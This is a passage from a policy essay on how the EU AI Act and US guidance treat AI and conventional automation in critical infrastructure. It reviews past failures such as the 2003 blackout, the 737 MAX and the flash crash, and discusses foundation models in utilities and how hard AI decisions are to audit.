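The dispute makes no difference for most of the earlier failures. Under ICCL's reading, the satellite system and perhaps the state estimator could count as AI. Relays, MCAS and the 9% program would not, because Recital 12 itself excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

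### What makes an infrastructure system high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. The amendment's recitals add that a system intended only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation has no safety function.

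The Act narrows this further for infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Taken literally, this includes a program that protects a power grid but not one that runs it. An AI version of automatic generation control could therefore be excluded because the grid needs it to function, although operators can manage without such a program for a while.

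The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, keep to a narrow reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the six functions that qualify:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance that could directly compromise the infrastructure
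- preventing harm by directly protecting the infrastructure
- controlling or limiting harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- controlling or supervising another system that does any of these

Systems that only inform, support or optimise don't qualify, and neither do those used solely for cybersecurity.

For a system to count as high-risk, the draft also requires that a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another. A designated company doesn't have to tell its supplier about its status, but it can require a compliant system in the contract.

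Designating operators individually suits a grid with a few large operators better than one with many small ones. In the Iberian blackout, many small solar installations disconnected when the voltage rose. No government would designate each of their owners. If AI controlled such installations, this part of the Act would not apply to them, even if many of them reacted the same way, although product safety law might.

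### Examples on each side of the line

The Commission's help site, in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, gives these among its draft examples:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
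| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |

The two electricity examples describe almost the same system, in which software looks for anomalies and a person decides what to do. The high-risk example mentions critical functions, but an operator checking anomalies on a grid will often be checking those functions. A supplier could change its product's classification by rewriting the description.

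The Commission also uses the fact that infrastructure can run without a system to support opposite conclusions. It classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, partly because operators could manage the bridge without it, which makes it comparable to an emergency button. It gives the same fact as part of its reason for not classifying a system that predicts road maintenance as high-risk.

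Another excluded system warns a grid control room about an approaching outage. The AI Act Service Desk reasons that operators decide how to respond, that the warning is only one of several precautions, and that a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning addresses false alarms but not alarms that fail to sound, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. The European Commission does count false negatives as failures in its draft on regulated products.

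The cloud examples are also a poor fit for the AWS outage. An AI fire alarm in one of its data centres would be high-risk, but an AI version of the software that emptied the database's address record would probably count as network operation and so not be high-risk. A fire endangers people more directly, but the outage spread through software meant to keep the service running.

### The imbalance forecast

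One example is a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, for instance in 15-minute intervals. A person supervises it, grid operators use it for planning, and it directly influences companies that trade electricity. The AI Act Service Desk accepts that a malfunction could mislead all of them, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it classes the system as not high-risk because the system has no direct link to the harm.

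Such a forecast could do damage even if every battery owner responds sensibly to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it wrongly predicts a shortage of 400 megawatts. Ten battery owners see that prices are likely to rise, and each prepares to supply 100 megawatts. If nobody coordinates them, the grid has a surplus of 1,000 megawatts. Even if the forecast had been right, the surplus would have been 600 megawatts.

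There is a good argument for limiting the high-risk class to systems with direct effects. A weather forecast or news report can also mislead a grid operator, and if every source of information that might contribute to a blackout were high-risk, the class would have no sensible boundary. Grids also carry reserves because forecasts are often wrong, and other programs correct the resulting imbalances.

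In 2003, FirstEnergy's brief loss of the program that adjusted its generators did no apparent harm, but the loss of its alarms, which only informed people, took away a chance to stop the blackout. This suggests that "direct" is the wrong place to draw the boundary. A better test might be whether operators have another way to notice that a system's information is wrong before they act on it.

"Safety component" has a broader meaning under the product rules than under the infrastructure rules. Under the European Commission's draft, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient can be a safety component, regardless of its purpose, if its malfunction could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Jones Day notes that the infrastructure reading appears to exclude systems with no protective function, even if their malfunction could create hazards. On that reading, an AI program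 that could destabilise a national grid would not be a safety component if it had no protective function.

Under the draft, according to Jones Day, AI systems that work together and jointly influence a high-risk decision must be assessed as a single "complex" system. That could cover a forecast linked to an automatic control program at one company, but it is much less likely to cover the separately designed programs of ten battery owners.

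### Trading and aviation

The EU AI Act does not list trading as a high-risk use, and Recital 55 explains why by basing the infrastructure category on failures that may endanger life and health on a large scale. The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's faulty router lost people a great deal of money but physically hurt no one. In its draft on regulated products, the European Commission says that purely financial loss does not count as endangering people or property. The financial uses that the Act does list, such as credit scoring, concern decisions about individuals.

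A market can be critical without being physically dangerous, and the EU's directive on critical entities includes trading venues. But the AI Act uses only that directive's list of digital infrastructure. This leaves AI in trading to financial regulators, who apply their existing rules to it, as in ESMA's 2026 briefing.

AI in an aircraft can be high-risk without appearing in Annex III, because aircraft are regulated products. If MCAS had been AI, it would probably have counted as a safety component. The European Commission gives lane assistance in a car as an example of a safety component, because it could steer the car into a collision, even if the manufacturer intended it only to improve the driving experience.

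But high-risk status has little effect in an aircraft, because the Act puts aviation in Section B, a group of industries to which almost none of its duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this instruction to more parts of aviation law and said it should not interfere with the industry's existing approval and enforcement arrangements. EASA's proposed rules for machine learning are partly a response to this instruction.

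The next table applies these tests to the systems described earlier, assuming that each is new, operates in the EU and, where this matters, belongs to a designated critical entity.

| System | AI as originally built? | If machine learning did the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's 9% program | No, a fixed formula | Not high-risk, because trading isn't listed |
| High-frequency traders' programs in 2010 | Unknown, because firms kept them secret | Not high-risk, for the same reason |
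| Knight's order router | No, fixed rules | Not high-risk, for the same reason |
| Automatic generation control | No, a fixed formula | Unclear, because it runs the grid more than it protects it |
| Protective relay | No, a fixed limit | High-risk, because it directly protects equipment |
| State estimator | Probably not | Possibly still not AI, and probably not high-risk if it only informs operators |
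| FirstEnergy's alarms | No, fixed limits | Unclear, with similar examples on both sides |
| Airbus flight control laws and MCAS | No, fixed rules | Probably high-risk, but under aviation law |
| BGP route selection | No, fixed rules | Possibly still not AI, and otherwise network optimisation |
| AWS's address automation | No, conventional automation | Probably not high-risk, as network operation |

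Only the relay clearly falls under the Act's own high-risk duties. That result is sensible, but assessing relays one at a time would not have revealed the danger in 2003, which came from how their settings combined.

### Dates and the exemption for systems already in use

None of these duties had taken effect by December 2026. They were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law was adopted on 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July.

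One reason was that the technical standards were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Many national authorities were also late in setting up supervision.

The consultation on the guidelines for high-risk systems closed on 23 June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by the start of December. It could still change the imbalance example or the condition about designated operators. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a separate consultation on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which some users of high-risk AI will have to do from December 2027. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment.

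Article 111(2) matters more for old infrastructure than any of these dates. High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that this exemption also covers new units of the same model. A supplier that lawfully sells one AI protection device in November 2027 can keep selling identical devices for years without meeting the new requirements.

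Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state-owned grid company's obligations could therefore depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

Some exemption of this kind is reasonable. Forcing every operator to reassess working equipment at once would be expensive, and rushed replacements carry risks. But infrastructure software lasts a long time. Knight's router still contained a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Suppliers may also put off major improvements to avoid the new duties. Small repairs should not trigger those duties, but people will disagree about which changes count as "significant".

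### The case for a narrow scope

The European Commission argues that the high-risk class should stay small mainly because many of these systems already have a regulator. Two sets of rules for one product would mean two assessments and perhaps two authorities that interpret the rules differently. In its draft, the Commission says the classification should be proportionate and targeted, and it encourages companies to add AI risks to the safety assessments they already make. The law firm William Fry says the Commission resisted pressure for a broader reading.

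The 2026 amendments take the same approach. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery into Section B alongside aviation, and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where an industry's own law gives at least equal protection.

The argument about duplication is strong for aircraft, whose approval process is far more demanding than anything in the AI Act. It has some force for power grids, which have their own technical rules. It is weakest for internet routing, where no regulator requires even a basic check that an announced route is true, so leaving network optimisation out of the high-risk class avoids little duplication.

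### American guidance

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, directing agencies to assess how AI could make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. The Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024, covering AI that malfunctions because of poor design as well as AI used in attacks. The guidelines were voluntary, but the order also required officials to work towards making at least parts of them mandatory. President Trump ended that plan when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

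Other guidance did not depend on the order. The standards agency NIST had published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, at the request of Congress. In December 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from several countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and valves. Under these principles, operators should consider whether they need AI at all, keep people responsible for safety decisions and plan for the AI's failure.

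The CISA principles focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply them to older, logic-based automation, so in that respect they cover more than the EU's definition. They would be useful to someone installing a new alarm system or imbalance forecast, whether or not the Commission's examples would class it as AI. Both the principles and NIST's framework are voluntary.

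An American operator must follow the law for its industry, such as NERC's standards, the FAA's approval process or the SEC's market access rule, whether or not its software counts as AI.

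## Why these systems were not governed as AI

The failures differ widely in how fast they were, who was regulating the system beforehand and how long a new rule took to arrive.

| Case | What failed | How fast | What people could still do | Regulator before | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Alarms, then relays | Over an hour of silence, then about 7 minutes | Cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron | NERC, with no power to fine | Binding standards after 4 years, an alarm monitor after 15 |
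| YouTube diversion, 2008 | An unchecked route | 2 minutes to spread | Announce competing routes | None | None after 18 years |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airspeed probes, then the handover | Under 4½ minutes | Lower the nose and recover | EASA and French authorities | Order to replace the probes after 3 months |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs in combination | 4½ minutes | Stop their own programs | SEC and CFTC | Pauses for single shares after 5 weeks |
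| Knight Capital, 2012 | One order router | 45 minutes | Disconnect the router | SEC | Regulation SCI after 2 years, which excludes brokers like Knight |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | MCAS, relying on one sensor | 13 minutes and about 6 minutes | Switch off the electric trim early | FAA | Certification law 2 years after the first crash |
| Facebook, 2021 | Backbone, then withdrawn routes | Minutes | Travel to the data centres | None for this risk | None |
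| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Voltage control | About 90 seconds | Very little | CNMC | Voltage control by wind and solar farms, approved after 2 months |
| AWS, 2025 | Address automation | Immediate, then spreading for hours | Repair the record by hand | EU financial regulators, who had not yet designated AWS | Designation under an existing law after 4 weeks |

Regulators who could already give orders acted within months of the flash crash, Air France 447 and the Iberian blackout. After the 2003 blackout, Congress first had to give a regulator the power to enforce standards. Nobody has that power over internet routing, which still has no binding rule. A rule adopted quickly isn't necessarily a good one, and Knight failed while a rule meant to prevent such accidents was in force. None of the rules in the table applies to a system because it counts as AI. Six explanations for this are plausible,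 and each fits some cases much better than others.

### Sector rules came first

Perhaps existing regulators were already responsible for these systems. This explanation fits the 737 MAX best. The FAA had been approving aircraft for decades before any legislature regulated AI by name, and a second authority would have repeated much of its work.

The explanation that existing sector rules kept out AI-specific scrutiny fits the YouTube diversion worst, because no sector rules covered false routes. The 2003 blackout is an intermediate case. NERC's voluntary standards had failed, yet NERC went on to write the binding ones. Having an institution in place seems to have mattered more than how well its rules had worked.

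### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for half a century that people stop calling a technique AI once it works. Vardi, in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits John McCarthy, who coined the field's name, with the best-known version: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, could trace that attribution only to October 2011, just after McCarthy's death.

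The idea is much older. O'Toole's earliest example dates from 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with defining AI as the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. In 1979, Pamela McCorduck described critics who responded to each new success by saying it wasn't thinking. The same year, Douglas Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, Tesler gives the original wording, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was criticizing people who define humanity by its intelligence and therefore keep redefining intelligence, which is a slightly different complaint from one about which programs get called AI.

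Some embedded automation stopped being called AI. According to Prospect, the software behind cruise control and fuel injection in cars once fell under AI research. Among the failures in the table, the state estimator in the 2003 blackout fits this pattern best, because the European Commission treats long use as a sign that a program isn't AI. This helps explain why the law might exclude a state estimator today, but it does little to explain why nobody regulated one as AI in 2003.

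The AI effect fits MCAS worst, because MCAS was never labelled AI in the first place. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep the new field separate from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Autopilots, relays and grid controls came from that older engineering tradition. For most of the systems in the table, this separate history is a better explanation than the AI effect.

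### Gradual adoption

Nobody has to decide whether to depend on a technology that spreads slowly enough. Internet routing is the best example, because networks adopted BGP one at a time and nobody had to approve their collective dependence on it.

Share trading, where the 2010 flash crash happened, is the weakest example of automation arriving without a formal decision for regulators to review. The SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which pushed the New York Stock Exchange to automate, but it reviewed the rule mainly for its effect on prices and competition.

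Small steps can also get past a review that does exist. The FAA formally approved the 737 MAX, but based its decision on an outdated description of MCAS.

### Private ownership and secret code

The flash crash fits this explanation best, because outside researchers still don't know the rules that most of the trading programs followed. The CFTC later tried to get access to traders' source code. In *Driverless Finance* (2020), the law professor Hilary Allen says the agency gave up under industry pressure. When it formally withdrew the plan in June 2020, commissioners gave other reasons, including doubts about whether demanding the code was constitutional.

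Secrecy is the weakest explanation in the case of internet routing, which went unregulated even though anyone can read the BGP specification. The FAA was entitled to see the details of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and still missed the danger.

Secret code may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a regulator could run the program in test mode and watch how it responds. Allen cites an estimate that a program of only 1,000 lines can have more than a trillion trillion possible paths, so reading the code is a poor way to predict what it will do. Secrecy also makes a program hard to inspect under any kind of law, so it explains weak regulation in general better than the lack of AI-specific scrutiny.

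### Human error and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame for a failure that he or she could barely control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Air France 447 is Elish's main aviation example and the best fit. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although the French investigators had described a combination of causes. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the probes could ice up.

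Elish thinks certification encourages people to blame the pilot. Under the FAA guidance she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, no approved part has malfunctioned, and the pilot is the only one to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight, however much of it the computers control. Blaming the pilot naturally leads to better pilot training, and gives people little reason to ask whether the software needs a different kind of oversight.

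Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and writes about public blame, not legal liability. Elish argues that the public mostly blamed the pilots for the Air France 447 crash, but the Paris appeals court eventually convicted Airbus and Air France in 2026.

The 737 MAX fits this pattern least well. The crew in the second crash had at first followed the FAA's advice to switch off the electric trim, which made it very hard to blame the pilots alone. Congress later changed how the FAA reviews assumptions about pilots.

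Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, whose software caused six known overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could not tell anything was wrong. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and they knew something was going wrong. Both were true of the 737 MAX, but most of the blame still moved to Boeing, so these conditions aren't enough to keep the blame on operators.

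In trading, people were more likely to blame a glitch. *Why Knight won't be the only one* (Cendrowski, 2012) refers to Knight's "$440 million software glitch", and WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* quotes the firm's chief executive calling it "a big bug". Both phrases suggest one faulty program, but the SEC found that controls were missing throughout the firm.

Early reports blamed the 2010 flash crash on a "fat-finger" typing error at Citigroup, but CNBC's *The lasting impact of the 2010 flash crash* (2014) says this theory was later discredited. When prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao five years after the crash, the journalist John Bates compared this to blaming lightning for starting a fire, according to Wikipedia's *2010 Flash Crash*. The SEC still acted quickly, so the search for a culprit explains the news coverage better than the rules.

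### What AI incident databases leave out

Several organisations keep databases of AI failures so that people in different industries can learn from them. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, tested how well these databases cover trading. They searched regulators' websites for incidents since 2010 and found 20 algorithmic trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. None appeared in any of the four databases they checked.

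Gupta and colleagues think this is because the databases' compilers rely on volunteers and news reports, while financial firms report trading failures to regulators confidentially. Publishing the details could unsettle a market, reveal a firm's methods or help predatory traders.

The finding doesn't extend to the most famous cases. The AI Incident Database lists the flash crash as *Incident 28* and the first 737 MAX crash as *Incident 3*. AVID (2023), another of the four, has an entry on MCAS. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AI Incident Database in 2020, used the flash crash as an example. Either the flash crash was not among the 20 errors or the search missed it. This explanation therefore best fits trading errors that get little news coverage, and it fits MCAS worst.

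The compilers also seem unsure what counts as AI. According to the AI Incident Database's notes, it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or only "sophisticated rules". A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does classify it as AI. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) does so because MCAS makes automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion broad enough to include a thermostat. OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023) also counts the early trading programs of the 1987 crash as AI. Software wrote both entries, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views. Still, the AI effect seems to have been reversed here, since hardly anyone called MCAS AI while it worked, but several databases did after the crashes.

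At most, gaps in these databases make embedded automation easier to overlook now. They can't explain why legislators paid little attention to it in the 1990s, before the databases existed.

Gupta and colleagues propose an international, partly public database to which only regulators would report. It would cover AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% above or below its 30-day average. Each report would have 15 fields, including the type of system, whether people were supervising it and whether a safety mechanism had activated. To protect firms' secrets, their trading would appear only as percentages, without dates or times.

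The database design was tested on 2,999 artificial records that a program generated from 20 real cases. In these records, the type of trading system explained about 2% of the variation in buying volumes, and the region explained less than 0.5%. These results depend heavily on how the program generated the records, so they can't show that the database would give early warning of a real crash.

Leaving out the times is a more serious weakness. Researchers could study how the flash crash spread because they could compare trades in Chicago and New York to the millisecond. If two regulators each reported their part of such an event without a date, nobody could be sure that the reports described the same event. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the omission makes it harder to tell which event led to which. It might be better to record the times and restrict who can see them.

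### Would the AI label have helped?

Calling a system AI would have prevented an accident only if the label had led someone to run a check that found the fault.

For MCAS, that check would have meant feeding one false angle-of-attack reading into the final version and seeing how ordinary crews coped in a simulator. The simulator would also have had to produce the other alarms. According to the Ethiopian investigators' report, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, the false readings also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Comparing the two sensors would have been even simpler, since they differed by about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight.

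The EU AI Act comes fairly close to requiring this, because high-risk systems must be resilient to faults and allow effective human oversight. But aviation already had a stricter and more precise rule against catastrophic single failures, and Boeing escaped it through its assumptions about pilots and an outdated safety assessment. An assessor under an AI law would probably have received the same documents. An AI label might have marked MCAS as something new, but Boeing was keen to present it as a minor change and would have had the same motive to avoid the label.

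Knight needed to check that all eight servers had the new code, and to stop the router automatically if its orders exceeded its customers' orders. AI laws don't specifically require firms to check that new code has reached every server. A general duty to manage risks might have led a careful firm to add the automatic stop, but Knight already had a duty to prevent duplicate orders and hadn't noticed that its controls failed to do so. ESMA now asks firms to compare their orders with their customers' orders, whether or not the software is AI.

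Human monitoring would have been a poor substitute for either check. Baxter and Cartlidge describe a laboratory experiment in which a bug made trading robots deal at prices far from normal. Although the market was much simpler than a real one, the researchers discovered the bug only when they analysed the results afterwards.

Checking whether Waddell & Reed's program had a price limit would have been useful before the flash crash, but it would have covered only one seller. To find the wider problem, somebody would have had to run many firms' programs together in a falling market with few buyers. The AI Act requires neither check, because it doesn't list trading as a high-risk use.

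### The argument for technology-neutral rules

A passenger is in the same danger whether the software pushing the nose down is a table of numbers or a neural network, and a rule based on possible harm covers both. A rule based on technique needs a threshold for what counts as AI, and MCAS, the protective relays and Waddell & Reed's 9% program would all have fallen below it. A threshold also gives firms a reason to describe new software as ordinary, or to keep an old program when a better one would bring extra duties.

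Sector regulators also understand the systems they regulate. Someone has to understand stalls to judge a stall warning, and has to understand reactive power to see why disconnecting customers can raise the voltage on a power grid. If a new technique creates a new problem, these regulators can add requirements for it, as EASA is doing with machine learning.

The record offers some support. Flying became far safer while computers took over much of the work. In share trading, research by Gao and Mizrach, cited by Wikipedia, found breakdowns in market quality in every year from 1993 to 2011. Apart from the financial crisis, there were fewer after Regulation NMS, and the number in 2010 was not unusual. Since that regulation also sped up automation, it is hard to argue that automated markets simply break down more often. However, a count of breakdowns doesn't show how bad the worst one could be.

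This argument holds only if a competent regulator exists and the danger falls within its jurisdiction. Internet routing has no such regulator. The flash crash only partly met the second condition, because it spread from the CFTC's jurisdiction into the SEC's.

### The argument that sector regulators miss shared risks

A regulator who checks firms one at a time can miss what their programs do together. Baxter and Cartlidge describe work by Johnson and colleagues, who studied share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found many violent swings that lasted less than a second, too short for people to take part. These "fractures" became much more frequent while the S&P 500 was falling fastest, though this doesn't prove that they caused the fall. Nobody could have seen the pattern by inspecting a single firm.

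Allen argues that financial regulators should act before anyone can measure the danger of a trading algorithm, much as society expects with driverless cars. Many of the people who lose their jobs in a financial crisis never chose to rely on such an algorithm, and regulators have limited means of containing the damage once a crisis has started. Under Allen's approach, firms would not have to prove that an algorithm is riskless, but regulators would presume that precaution is worth its cost.

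Allen also explains why firms might not fix the problem themselves. Shorter programs run faster, so high-frequency trading firms have a reason to leave out instructions for events that may never happen. Machine learning can't easily make up for the missing instructions. Driverless cars can pool their experience of rare situations, which keep occurring somewhere in the fleet. But a financial crisis may come decades after the last one and hit everybody at once, leaving the algorithms no time to learn. If many firms have handed their decisions to similar algorithms, they may all make the same mistake.

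Allen proposes that firms get approval before they use a financial algorithm. To get it, they would have to study the algorithm's effects on the whole financial system. Regulators would also hold war games in which different firms' algorithms face an invented crisis together. This is close to the check that nobody made before the flash crash. Allen warns that algorithms that all train on the same crisis could become more alike, and suggests that regulators keep changing the scenarios.

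Approval in advance is the less convincing of the two proposals. The 737 MAX went through one of the most demanding approval processes in any industry, and the FAA still had to leave much of the work to Boeing. Trading firms change their programs far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Allen concedes that such tests predict less in finance than in physical systems, because traders adapt their plans. Allen also says the article is meant to balance writing about the benefits of financial technology. War games seem more promising, if firms bring the programs they actually use. The Bank of England's simulations of AI trading agents are a step towards this.

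Financial regulators would carry out Allen's proposals, so the rules would apply across financial firms but not to other industries. Even within finance there are gaps, because some American firms have no regulator responsible for financial stability and some programmers who create digital assets don't work for a regulated firm.

Lessons from one industry can take a long time to reach another. The same type of software error, a race condition, occurred at FirstEnergy in 2003 and AWS in 2025. Baxter and Cartlidge compared trading with aviation because they thought traders were repeating problems that aviation had already dealt with, but no regulator was responsible for making that comparison. An authority responsible for AI in every industry could do so in principle. However, under the EU's definition of AI, it probably would not have received a report about either race condition, because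 both programs were conventional software.

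## Where foundation models now sit in infrastructure

By late 2026 power companies were using machine learning to forecast demand and find faulty equipment, and had begun using language models to read some of their documents. Almost all of these tools advise people. The clearest reports of a foundation model changing a running system by itself come from cloud computing, where some companies let AI agents repair their software.

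A model advises when a person decides what to do with its output, and acts when its output changes something without a person's decision. Press releases often blur this difference, and they tend to describe new partnerships, pilots and tools in daily use in much the same terms.

### Electricity

Utilities use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, manage trees near power lines and coordinate small generators, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Programs like these usually learn one task from data about that task, so most are not foundation models. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, says it uses AI for customer service, mapping and inspections, and to find equipment problems before they affect anyone. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, which is useful because trees brought down three of the lines that failed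 in Ohio in 2003.

Language models in infrastructure mostly handle text. In 2024 the utility PG&E installed a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to help staff search the plant's records. In July 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to test generative AI software that reads reports of planned outages, which engineers had been reading themselves. Such a tool only advises, but its mistakes could still matter. In 2003 the Midwest's grid operator lost the use of its state estimator because the program's model of the grid treated an out-of-service power line as working. An AI summary that left out one line's outage could cause the same kind of error.

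Utilities are also cautious buyers. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, writes that every utility wants to be "the third in line" to try a new technology, which leaves many tools stuck in pilot projects. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, finds that AI supports demand forecasts and maintenance decisions, but that uneven results and results nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

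The US government is trying to speed this up through the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that funds AI for science and energy. Its first-year cohort has 297 projects, only some of which concern the grid (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes funding for tools that would help manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which check whether the grid can cope with a new power station or data centre.

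GridFM is the grid project closest to a foundation model, and Brookhaven Lab and its partners have three years of research funding for it. They want it to simulate, within 24 hours, a billion scenarios for adding new loads to the grid. One engineer would need about nine years of full-time work to check one in a thousand of those scenarios at a minute each. Engineers would probably use a conventional simulation to recheck any scenario that GridFM marked as dangerous, but they would have less reason to recheck one that it wrongly marked as safe.

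Random checks would help, up to a point. If engineers rechecked 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios labelled safe and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was wrong. A billion such scenarios could still include up to a million mistakes. Such checks may be acceptable for comparing possible data centre sites, where engineers can study the chosen site again before building. They would be a much weaker basis for running the grid from minute to minute.

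Other projects are also at the research stage. Arizona State University will develop planning tools with grid operators (ASU, 2026), and the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The most ambitious project is a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the Energy Department, which aims to cut licensing paperwork and automate the control of nuclear reactors (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

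| Use | Stage | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and prioritising maintenance | In use at some utilities | Advises |
| Analysing drone data on trees, New York Power Authority | In use | Advises |
| Searching records, Diablo Canyon | In use | Advises |
| Reading outage reports, CAISO | Pilot planned in 2025 | Advises |
| Planning new connections, ERCOT and MIT | Research | Would advise |
| Simulating new loads, GridFM | Research | Would advise |
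| Controlling nuclear reactors, Microsoft and the Energy Department | Partnership reported in July 2026 | Would act |

### New York asks utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. They must also submit their AI policies, which the commission will compare with widely accepted AI governance frameworks. After that they must report twice a year and say whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

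The commission warned of a "growing dependency" on AI, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). Its concerns include invented answers, cyberattacks, configuration mistakes and "functional brittleness", which usually means that software works well until conditions change. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that did not exist a few years ago. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers.

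The warning is a judgement, because the commission did not yet know how much AI the utilities use and ordered the inventory to find out. A list of uses won't fully measure dependence, since a utility may have a hundred AI tools it could switch off tomorrow and one it could not. It would help to ask what staff would do if each tool were unavailable for a day, and when they last did the job without it.

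This is AI-specific scrutiny by a sector regulator, which defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The EU's definition also requires that the system infer how to produce its outputs. The part of New York's definition that Utility Dive quotes does not include this condition, so it could cover a protective relay or automatic generation control, neither of which would count as AI under the EU's definition.

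Utilities may not report such systems. The commission's question about the type of model has no obvious answer for a relay with a fixed limit, and a utility has little reason to volunteer thousands of such relays. If utilities list only machine-learning systems, the inventory will leave out the kind of software that spread the 2003 blackout into New York.

### Working out afterwards what a model did

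In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to determine afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. This is one person's assessment, not a survey result, but there are good technical reasons to believe it.

AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that can give different answers to the same question, as Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains. Suppose an AI agent makes 20 decisions in the course of a task and, given identical information, would repeat each of them 95% of the time. The chance that a second run follows the same path is

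0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so investigators who rerun the task will usually see something different. They may not be able to rerun it at all if the supplier has since replaced the model or someone has edited a document that the agent read.

Conventional software can also be hard to investigate. GE Energy took about eight weeks to find the bug that had silenced FirstEnergy's alarms. But its engineers had the program and could fully explain the error once they found it, which nobody can yet do for an error made by a large language model.

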